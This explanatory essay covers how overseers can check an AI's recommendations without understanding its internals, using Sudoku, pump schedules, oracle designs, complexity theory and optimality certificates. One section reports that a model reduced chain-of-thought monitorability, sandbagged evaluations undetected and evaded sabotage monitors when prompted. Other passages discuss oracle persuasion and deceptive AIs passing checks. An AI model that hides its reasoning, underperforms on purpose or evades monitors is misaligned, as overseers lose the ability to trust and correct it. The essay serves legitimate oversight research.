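# Checking an AI's recommendations without understanding how it reached them

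## What an output check is and why one is wanted

An output check tests an answer without using any knowledge of how it was produced. Such checks matter in AI safety because people may have to decide whether to act on an AI system's advice when they could not have worked it out themselves and cannot follow how the system reached it.

The simplest case is checking a completed Sudoku from a stranger. The checker confirms that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, then compares the grid with the digits printed in the original puzzle, since the stranger could have supplied the solution to a different one. If the grid passes both checks, it is correct, whatever the stranger's skill, method or motives. *Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses Sudoku to contrast solving, which takes a search through many possibilities, with checking, which is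 quick, though researchers dispute how far that contrast extends beyond puzzles.

Suppose a water company asks an AI which pumps to run at which hours over the coming week. An engineer, the *overseer*, has to decide whether to follow the schedule it produces. The schedule is a *recommendation*, meaning any single output offered for people to act on, such as a drug design or a piece of software. Some checks are easy, such as confirming that no tank overflows or runs dry, that the pressure stays above the required minimum and that the electricity bill goes down. A list of such requirements is a *specification*, a written statement of what a recommendation must satisfy before the overseer accepts it.

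The engineer may have left something off the list. For example, one of the mains may be corroded and unable to take full pressure until a crew repairs it. A schedule could then satisfy every item on the list and still burst the main. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an AI that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

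A drug design is even harder to check. A chemist can test whether the proposed molecule binds to the protein it is meant to block, but no one can fully check that it is safe for patients, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a molecule can harm a body. *Oversight* uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work without clear, objective criteria of success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about handing safety research to AI agents, adds to its definition the condition that human judgement of the work is systematically flawed. If that is right, a second opinion helps less than one would hope, because experts who share a blind spot tend to miss the same thing.

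### Three questions

A Sudoku makes it easy to run together three questions that come apart as soon as the recommendation concerns pumps or molecules:

1. Does the recommendation meet the specification?
2. Is the specification what the overseer actually wants?
3. Are the consequences of acting on the recommendation acceptable?

A Sudoku solution only has to meet the specification. The rules cover everything anyone wants from a solved puzzle, and a mistake does little harm.

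Checking that the pumping schedule meets the specification is mostly arithmetic. The checker adds up the flows hour by hour and compares the tank levels with the limits. Even careful arithmetic can't show whether the specification is what the company wants, because it won't reveal a missing rule, such as one about the corroded main. Programmers have long experience of this problem. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes code that does damage by following its instructions to the letter when the programmer meant something else, and traces the story back to the golem of Prague.

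Following a recommendation can have bad consequences even when the specification is as good as the company could make it. For example, a schedule might move most of the pumping to the night, when electricity is cheap. One company that does this saves money, but if every company in the region gets the same advice and follows it, night-time demand rises and electricity is no longer cheap then, even though each schedule met its own specification. A trial run on a computer model of the pipes would not reveal this either, because the model leaves out the electricity market. It would reveal the weak main only if somebody had told the modellers about the corrosion.

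### Why overseers cannot simply read the system instead

An obvious alternative is to look inside the AI to see why it chose this schedule, but no line of code gives the reason. With ordinary software, finding the reason is possible in principle because a programmer wrote each step. Present AI systems are neural networks, which contain a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says such models are useful because they learn internal algorithms that no programmer wrote. Whatever led the AI to schedule pump four to start at two in the morning is somewhere in those weights.

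*Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to reverse-engineer these learned algorithms. Its practitioners propose that some internal quantity plays a certain role, predict how changing it would affect the output, and then change it inside the running model to test the prediction. This is a demanding standard, and the results so far are real but small in scale. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most of the detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, and explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, is still far from explaining how a frontier system plans or deceives. The survey also reports that intervening directly on a model's internal activity gives strong causal evidence but is slow, while faster methods only estimate the effect.

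Researchers can also find part of a mechanism without finding all of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a component that retrieves facts about Paris. Researchers may show that it contributes to an answer without knowing whether other components do too. Most current methods for tracing mechanisms also explain only how a model produces one particular token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and a week's pumping schedule could easily contain thousands. The review treats these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls interpretability indispensable but reports that it gives only partial explanations, and of processes simpler than the abilities people most want explained. The case for output checks therefore rests on the current state of the science, which could change, but an engineer who needs a schedule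 for Monday cannot wait for that.

Many current systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. An overseer could read this *chain of thought*, but *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a written rationale can be plausible without matching the computation that produced the answer. Recent evidence also suggests that chains of thought may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's monitorability (roughly, how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the written reasoning) fell compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information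 there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and on some sabotage tasks it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so they are evidence that it can, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and it rates Astra as better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But if a system can keep its written reasoning clean when it has something to hide, clean reasoning gives an overseer less assurance than it used to. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

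The trend may also continue because of how models are designed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, and that several safety experts were alarmed less by its effect on Astra than by the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned in steps that humans could not understand at all.

### The oracle proposal

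The idea of judging an AI's answers without examining the AI itself is older than any of these models. It developed around proposals for an *oracle*, a very capable AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard early analysis is *Thinking inside the box* (2012) by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

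Oracle AIs were attractive partly for political reasons. People with opposed values would never agree on what an AI that acts on its own should do, but *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that they could agree on what makes an oracle safe: it stays in its box and answers accurately.

Confining an oracle AI is the easier half of the problem, because an oracle that cannot act on the world can still recommend a device for people to build. The same paper describes the risk that brilliant technology will contain "poison pills" that nobody can detect, and the risk that the oracle will persuade people through conversation. It recounts role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He succeeded in three of five attempts using only argument, although each gatekeeper stood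 to win ten dollars by refusing. Five games are a small sample, and Yudkowsky is not a superintelligence, but the games make it harder to assume that a gatekeeper will refuse.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore assume a perfect box and ask how to make the answers safe. One of their designs is the *counterfactual oracle*. On most occasions, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. On a few occasions, chosen at random, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule. The rule, such as minus the squared error, is chosen so that the oracle does best by honestly reporting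 the expected value of *F*. Since the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating them.

This design is ingenious, but it moves the difficulty to the automatic system, which has to perform its own output check. The design works only for questions precise enough for a machine to score. An answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if somebody actually tests the treatment on the hidden occasions.

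The authors' own demonstration also shows how the three questions can separate. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast stays hidden, each company earns a fixed amount. When investors see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the forecast was. A company that would have earned 6, with a published forecast of 6, therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, so it met its specification perfectly. Its error on published forecasts did not, because publication changed the thing it was forecasting. (A published forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come exactly true, and would have been true only because somebody published it.)

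Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators already consider safe, in the extreme case yes or no. If five bits is the longest message that the operators trust, they cannot ask two oracles for five bits each, because two messages that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Five bits can distinguish only 32 answers and cannot hold a useful pumping schedule or drug design, so people would still have to judge the kind of advice they would most want from such a machine.

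### What a passed check is evidence of

A passed check is evidence about that output, but not about the AI's aims. An enemy can give you a correct Sudoku solution and still be an enemy. Similarly, an AI that supplies a sound schedule this week could still supply a ruinous one next month, when the engineer is on holiday.

Shah and colleagues call harm a *mistake* if the AI did not know it would cause it, as with the transmission line, and *misalignment* if the AI caused it knowingly and against the developer's intent. Their example of misalignment is a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. (They use "know" very broadly, so that a learned bias counts.) Ordinary testing works well against mistakes, because mistakes aren't designed to evade the tests. The same tests may be much less effective against a system that is trying to get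 a bad answer through. *Oversight* compares this to software security, where the defender has to rule out every hole because an attacker needs only one.

Many checks that seem to concern only the output also depend on beliefs about who produced it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation (reading a textbook to see whether its claims hold up) from process-focused evaluation (asking about the professors who wrote it and its peer review), and observes that most real judgements mix the two. In his example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is so detailed and consistent. That is good evidence only if Bob could not have invented such a story, and a superintelligent Bob could. Similarly, a code review might catch every accidental bug but miss those an employee hid on purpose.

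This suggests that we can tell how pure an output check is by asking whether it would still work if the author were skilled and wanted to defeat it. Checking the rows and columns of a Sudoku would still work, but relying on an engineer's feeling that a schedule "looks like the work of somebody who knows pumps" would not.

Repeated checks can support a somewhat wider conclusion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively testing perhaps a thousand of its answers. The testers have to pick these answers at random after the oracle has replied, because a system that can tell which answers will be tested may behave differently on them. A good score then gives a fair estimate of how far to trust the remaining answers. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of questions in the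 sample, and an overseer often turns to a more capable AI for questions that people could not have solved.

### Two ways for a check to go wrong

A check can pass a faulty or harmful recommendation, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail a sound one, which is a *false rejection*. With a Sudoku, both errors come only from carelessness, such as misreading a 7 as a 1, but with a pumping schedule they can happen even when the checker does everything right. The schedule that bursts the corroded main is falsely accepted because a rule is missing. A rule that no tank may fall below half full might cause a false rejection if the better schedule safely lets one tank dip to 45% for an hour.

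For a fixed method of checking, reducing false acceptances usually increases false rejections, and vice versa. An overseer who adds rules and tightens limits will let through fewer bad schedules but turn away more good ones. At the extreme, a check that rejects everything lets through nothing harmful, but nothing useful either. False acceptances get most of the attention, since a burst main or a poisonous drug may be impossible to undo. But false rejections are a particular problem when the adviser is more capable than the overseer. People consult such an adviser because its best answers may be ones no human expert would have proposed, and a checker who rejects whatever looks strange will reject those answers.

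## Deciding whether a recommendation can be checked

A checker can keep both false acceptances and false rejections rare only for some kinds of recommendation. A Sudoku solution, for example, is hard to produce but easy to confirm. Computer scientists have defined this property exactly, and their definition covers fewer cases than optimists about output checks often imply by arguing as if most advice were like a Sudoku.

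### What the puzzle analogy takes from mathematics

Computer scientists use the name *NP* for a class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Take the question "Does this puzzle have a solution?" and write *x* for one particular puzzle. The question belongs to NP if somebody can write a checking procedure *V* that reads *x* together with some extra information *w*, the *certificate*, and meets these conditions:

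- If the answer for *x* is yes, at least one certificate makes *V* accept.
- If the answer for *x* is no, no certificate makes *V* accept.
- The length of the certificate and the running time of *V* grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*, such as its square or cube.

For Sudoku, the certificate is the filled grid. On a grid with *s* cells to a side, the checker reads each cell once for its row, once for its column and once for its box, or 3*s*² readings in all. That is 243 for a standard 9-by-9 puzzle and 30,000 for a 100-by-100 grid that uses the numbers from 1 to 100. If half the cells of the larger grid are blank, there are 10^10,000 ways to fill them in.

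The condition about "no" answers makes the stranger's motives irrelevant. If a puzzle has no solution, nobody can supply a grid that passes, however clever or deceptive they are. The puzzle analogy relies on this guarantee and on the check being easy. Less obviously, it also relies on somebody having stated the question in exact terms before the answer arrived.

A question can be in NP even if its answer is easy to find, such as whether a list of numbers contains a 7. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in NP have no fast method of solution, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is as hard as anything in NP, so if the conjecture is true, no method solves every such puzzle quickly. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*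 (Cook, 2024) gives a more practical example. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people read too much into the mathematical case that checking a solution is easier than finding one. His *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The mathematics therefore supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

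### A question about Sudoku that is hard to check

Even in Sudoku, some claims are hard to check. Puzzle setters usually promise that a puzzle has exactly one solution. A correctly filled grid shows that it has at least one, and a second would disprove the promise. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm the promise for every puzzle, because that means ruling out every other grid.

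Some puzzles have a short proof that their solution is unique. If a solver can fill every cell with a forced move, the list of moves shows that there was no alternative. With other puzzles, the solver has to try one possibility after another, and the possibilities can multiply. A computer can try them all almost instantly for a newspaper puzzle, but this gets harder as the grids grow. If every puzzle with a unique solution had a short proof of uniqueness, then every question in NP would have short proofs for its "no" answers as well as its "yes" answers, and most computer scientists doubt that.

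Much of what an overseer means by "safe" has the same form as the promise that there is only one solution. Suppose the water company serves 20 districts, and demand in each can be high or low. Checking that the schedule keeps the pressure up under one pattern of demand takes one calculation. Checking that *no* pattern brings the pressure too low means ruling out failure in all 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, or about a trillion with 40 districts. Finding a thousand good patterns doesn't establish the claim, because any one of the rest could refute it. Sometimes there is a shortcut. If the engineer can show that extra demand anywhere can only lower the pressure, a single calculation with demand high in every district covers all the other patterns.

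A reply under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a more sinister example, a plan that may or may not contain a hidden, world-ending message. Even if there is no such message, that isn't easy to confirm by looking at the plan. The reply suggests that it may be even harder to check whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world, because the answer depends on what the AI would do next and how it would respond to anything people might do to stop it.

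### Tasks that are quicker, equal or slower to check

Most recommendations don't answer a mathematical question, so an overseer needs a rougher measure. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares how long a piece of work takes to check with how long it takes to do. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes about as much work as adding them. Checking can also take far longer than doing the work. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

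Whether a task is easier to check than to do depends on which property the checker cares about. Wei counts building a website like Instagram as such a task, because it takes engineers years but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

Tasks that are as hard to check as to do are a problem for overseers, who may have turned to the AI because they lacked the skill that checking requires. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes the same problem in university mathematics, where some checks take little effort and others need nearly as much competence as doing the work. Osano proposes that students delegate to an AI only as much as they can independently verify.

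Wei is mainly interested in training. Developers can train an AI by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the better attempts, and for that they need a way to score each attempt. His *verifier's law* is that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks this down into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
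3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

An overseer deciding on a single recommendation often doesn't need a test that is fast, can check many recommendations at once, or can rank them. A drug company with one promising molecule, for example, can wait months for a result. But it still needs agreement on what a good result would be, and a test that tracks real quality.

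As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI systems have since solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI gets good at checkable tasks, but it provides much less evidence about other tasks, because researchers rarely measured them. If the law holds, AI will tend to be furthest ahead of people on the tasks where they least need to trust it, because they can check its answers.

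Because of the law, it also matters exactly what a check confirms. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, the kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve, an automated guess-and-check system, works on. A program can confirm that the eleven fit without overlapping and then measure the outer hexagon. This shows that the answer beats the previous record, but not that it is the smallest possible, because that is again a claim about every other arrangement.

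### Whether most work is easy to check

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had doubted that people could verify the most consequential plans an AI might propose. It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to tell whether a quantum computer works than to build one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it. Christiano thinks the same is true of philosophy papers, though he grants that the evidence there is less objective.

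Many of his examples assume some help. The person judging the software gets to use it, hears a clear explanation of how it works and receives good tests from the programmer. Judging a machine learning paper may require independent replications or access to the code. An overseer can reasonably ask a colleague for this kind of help and can ask an AI for it too, but if the AI had bad intentions, it would be supplying some of the evidence against itself.

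Wentworth's counterexamples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) are things in his own house, such as his keyboard, flip-flops and refrigerator. He thinks that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had never noticed, and that fixing the fault would have been worth the cost to him. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. One of his examples is a chair and screen that hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts later, and finding out why takes some investigation. He expects safety research that people outsource to AI to have the same kind of unnoticed faults.

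It is hard to know how common such faults are. According to a reply under the post, the claim is testable, but testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many different objects in depth. One commenter reports that looking into popular products mostly turned up clever features they hadn't known about, rather than faults. They add that anybody can find possible improvements in any object with enough effort, so the argument depends on how much effort it takes.

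A commenter who shares Christiano's view made a different objection, that the post argues against the wrong claim. Christiano's claim was that checking is *easier than generation*, and Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is *easy*. Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against Christiano only if it would be easier to build a better refrigerator from scratch than to notice them. (Another commenter thought that the post misdescribed Christiano's views altogether.)

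Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one and still be hard to do reliably, as with the four-colour theorem. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. He had made an honest mistake, but mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the error. Checking Kempe's proof was still much easier than proving the theorem, which nobody managed until 1976.

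So an overseer can agree with Christiano that checking is easier than doing the work and still miss a serious fault. That comparison suits someone deciding whether to buy a chair or make one, where a missed fault means a sore neck. But the water company can also keep last week's schedule. If a missed fault in the new schedule could burst a main, it matters little that checking it was easier than writing it. Wentworth makes the same point about dangerous AI systems in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, arguing that if people's survival depends on even one property they can't easily check, that is enough to block outsourcing, however many other properties they can check.

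### Choosing a fridge

Wentworth also argues that most real-world problems are outside NP, using the choice of a new fridge as an example. To put the question "Which fridge is best for me by my own long-term values?" into NP, he would have to write an exact test that a fridge passes only if it is the best one. He says he couldn't do this even if the test could include a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as his long-term values. An AI could give him a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, but he would have no way to tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

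A reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that this has little to do with NP. Problems outside NP are normally exact questions for which nobody knows a short, quickly checkable proof, whereas the fridge question isn't exact. If somebody could write a formula for how good a fridge is that was quick to compute, a computer could score every fridge and pick the best without any certificate. The difficulty is deciding what to ask for, which faster computers don't help with.

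The reply seems right, and it makes the argument less worrying for some recommendations and more worrying for others. A buyer rarely needs the best fridge. One that keeps food below 5 °C, fits the gap and costs less than £500 is probably good enough, and those criteria are easy to check. But if nobody can put into words what matters most about a recommendation, checking it against a written list will miss that.

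### Programs that halt

Wentworth's mathematical counterexample is a task that is easy to do but impossible to check. A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Suppose such a procedure, *H*, existed. A programmer could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, looping forever if *H* predicts that *D* will halt and halting if *H* predicts that it will loop. *H* would therefore be wrong about *D*, so *H* cannot exist.

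One reply in the discussion is that Wentworth compares two different problems, producing *some* program that halts and checking whether *any* given program halts. If the solver and the checker face the same yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help an overseer who went to the AI because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

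Another reply compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which is easy because one can make it twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some thought about what exactly "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, somebody who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and wait for one that does, such as a program without loops or recursion.

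This works if the reviewer can recognize doubtful cases. A deceptive adviser will look for cases that seem obvious but aren't. One commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* points out that a reviewer can reject an output they are unsure about, so the dangerous outputs are those they feel sure about while overlooking something. The commenter expects these to be rare with a good reviewer, but that is a hunch.

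One defender of the view that checking is easy expected that even if a trick fooled somebody, another person could point out the mistake, and asked for counterexamples. The other side replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples, so not having seen any means little. The defender answered that people can settle such arguments in software, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow her reasoning. The defender had also looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and judged that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

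That is good evidence that people can confirm a fault when somebody shows it to them. Jan Leike relies on the same fact in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he suggests using a second language model to point out possible bugs, because judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. But confirming that a bug exists is different from confirming that there are none, just as finding a second solution to a Sudoku is different from proving that there isn't one. If an AI reports faults one at a time, its overseer has good reason to fix each one but no proof that none remain.

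### Accepting only what is easy to check

An overseer who sends back anything doubtful only needs to be able to check the outputs they accept, not every possible output. Web developers already work this way. HTML can contain harmful code, and it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. Many websites therefore don't let users write HTML and offer a simpler format, such as Markdown, where it is much easier to make sure no harmful code gets through.

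The water company could likewise accept only schedules that start each pump at most twice a day and keep every tank between 60% and 90% full, because its engineers understand how the pipes behave under those conditions. It would send any other schedule back to the AI, even one that might be better. The company would therefore reject some good schedules, and it would lose more by doing so as the AI becomes more capable.

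The policy also requires that some version of the goal be checkable. A company can't ask a chemist for a drug so simple that its safety is obvious, the way it can ask a programmer for a simpler program. Wentworth suggests that when an important property is hard to check, achieving it becomes the main bottleneck, because people can usually outsource the properties that are easy to check. An AI could do nearly all the work on a drug and still leave the company to determine whether the drug is safe enough to sell.

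### What the impossibility results rule out

Several mathematical results seem to show that checking an AI's work is hopeless. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the halting problem to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to AI safety.

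The proof connects safety to the halting problem. For any program *A*, we can write a new program that runs *A* in isolation and, if *A* finishes, opens the valve that empties the town's reservoir. The new program opens the valve if and only if *A* halts. A procedure that could always determine whether a program would open the valve could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

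The theorem concerns a procedure that has to work for *every* program. It may still be possible to prove that one particular program never opens the valve, and often this is easy, for example when the program contains no command that operates valves. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the theorem doesn't cover facts about how a program is written, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. Many recommendations aren't programs. An hourly on-off schedule for twelve pumps over a week is a list of 2,016 settings, and working out the tank levels it would produce is a finite calculation.

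Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues more generally that checking never guarantees correctness and gives only a probability of it, which rises as people add more checks. He reasons that whoever checks a proof may make a mistake, so somebody has to check the checker, and so on. The chain typically ends with a single human, whose mind nobody can verify.

This rules out certainty, even about a Sudoku, since the person checking it might misread a digit, but they can still be confident enough to act. If each of two independent checkers would miss a fault one time in a thousand, both would miss it one time in a million. But checkers who learned from the same textbook may not be independent, and may miss the same fault.

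Gumbau Mezquita's own main result is a trilemma. No general procedure for certifying the safety of a highly capable AI can be at once infallible, complete (certifying every system that is safe) and fast enough to use. An overseer can give up completeness by accepting only what is easy to check, which means rejecting some safe systems. He also argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether an AI certified as safe today will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The argument covers AI supervisors too, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

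These results are mainly obstacles to certifying the AI, which checking its output doesn't require. A program can check a Sudoku without being generally intelligent, and a pumping schedule on paper doesn't change after it is checked. Gumbau Mezquita allows that one fixed structure at one instant can be verified, though he shows that it may take impractically long. The results do matter when the recommendation is a program that keeps changing. If the AI recommends a pump controller that learns as it runs, the company can infer little about the version running in a year from a check of the first version.

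### Sorting recommendations

Before checking a recommendation, an overseer can list everything that has to go right for it to work, and work out the earliest anyone could find out that each item had gone wrong. One recommendation usually contains several kinds of items, so it makes sense to classify each item separately and worry most about those whose failure would do the most damage.

Some items are *fully specified*, meaning that the overseer can write a test in advance and would accept anything that passed it, even from an enemy. The limits on tank levels and the factors of a large number are examples. It still matters whether an item covers one case or all cases, because a claim that no pattern of demand will cause a failure can be exact and yet take far too long to check.

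Others are *testable by trial*: nobody can settle them on paper, but somebody can try them and see. In the discussion under Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the commenter DirectedEvolution points out that anyone could see the Apollo 11 astronauts land on the Moon and return, and that a conventional trial could show that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked. An item belongs here only if the trial reveals what matters soon enough and a failed trial does tolerable harm. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for an app to keep track of his customers. He could tell that the app was slow and buggy, but only after he had paid for it, and he hadn't known how to recognise a competent developer beforehand. Testing by trial also depends on the methods available. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but in his time there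 was no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked.

An item is *open to judgement only* when no test or trial would settle it. Whether the water company should replace an old main now or keep bills low for another year depends on how much its customers value each, and people can disagree about that even after seeing all the figures. Some judgements are still better than others. Wentworth notes that placebos easily fool patients, while other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. An overseer without that kind of expertise should put more items in this group than an expert would.

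The remaining items are *checkable only after the consequences have arrived*. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had built, sold and lived with them, sometimes for decades. The effect on electricity prices when every water company in a region follows the same advice also belongs here, unless somebody models the market first. Waiting doesn't always settle the question. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers building a product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. When it fails after launch, the worker who made the backup yellow connector still can't tell whether the connector was at fault.

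## Asking for an answer with a proof or test attached

An overseer who receives only an answer may have to do most of the checking from scratch. If an AI says that no pumping schedule would save more money than the one it recommends, the engineer would have to rule out all the others, and there are far too many to try. But she can ask the AI to attach a certificate, which is extra information that, for some problems, lets her check the claim with a few lines of arithmetic.

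### Proving that no plan is better

Suppose the water company wants to pump more water at night, when electricity is cheap. Each megalitre (a million litres) that the eastern pumping station moves to the night saves £300, and each megalitre that the western station moves saves £200. The stations share a main that can carry 4 megalitres a night, and the eastern station can pump at most 2. Write *x* and *y* for the megalitres that the eastern and western stations pump at night, and count the savings in hundreds of pounds. The company wants to make 3*x* + 2*y* as large as possible within these limits:

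- *x* + *y* ≤ 4
- *x* ≤ 2
- *x* and *y* are not negative.

The AI recommends *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, which obeys the limits and saves 10, or £1,000 a night. To show that no plan saves more, it attaches two numbers, 2 and 1, called *multipliers*. The engineer multiplies the first limit by 2, which gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, and the second by 1, which leaves *x* ≤ 2. Adding the two gives

3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10.

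The left-hand side is the saving, so no plan within the limits can save more than 10. The AI's plan saves exactly 10, so it is the best possible. The engineer doesn't need to know how the AI found the plan or the multipliers, and a dishonest AI couldn't have fooled her. If it had claimed that *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, which saves 9, was the best plan, it would have needed multipliers showing that no plan within the limits saves more than 9. No such multipliers exist, because another plan saves 10.

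This is a small *linear program*, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the unknown quantities. In general, the goal is to maximise *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, where *x* is now the whole list of unknowns. The certificate is a list *u* of nonnegative multipliers such that every entry of *A*ᵀ*u* is at least as large as the matching entry of *c*. Then *c*·*x* ≤ *u*·*Ax* ≤ *u*·*b* for every permitted *x*, so a permitted plan for which *c*·*x* equals *u*·*b* must be the best. By the *strong duality* theorem, multipliers that give this equality exist whenever a linear program has a best solution. An overseer can therefore require a certificate without ever having to reject the best plan for lack of one.

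The engineer might still reject the plan because the AI supplied a poor certificate. Multipliers of 3 and 0 give 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 12, which shows only that no plan saves more than 12. The plan is as good as before, but the certificate doesn't rule out another plan that saves 11. She can ask the AI for better multipliers.

Real pumping schedules are harder to certify, because a pump is either on or off and the duality theorem doesn't cover problems with whole-number choices. Programs that solve such problems often supply a partial certificate instead. For example, one might find a schedule that costs £10,200 a week and prove that no schedule costs less than £10,000. The engineer then knows that she is overpaying by at most 2%, which may be close enough for her purposes.

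### A valid certificate for the wrong problem

Suppose the pipe out of the western station is corroded and can safely carry only 1 megalitre a night, but nobody put this in the model. The recommended plan sends 2 megalitres through the pipe, which would burst it. The certificate is still valid. It proves that no plan within the stated limits saves more than 10, and this remains true with the extra limit *y* ≤ 1, because an extra limit only removes plans. The best safe plan is *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, which saves 8. (Its certificate is three times *x* ≤ 2 plus twice *y* ≤ 1.) An engineer who rechecked the first certificate would find no error in it and would not learn about the corroded pipe.

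The model can also be too strict. If the shared main can really carry 5 megalitres, the company could pump 2 from the east and 3 from the west and save 12. The AI's plan would then be safe but would lose £200 a night, even though it again came with a valid certificate that it was the best.

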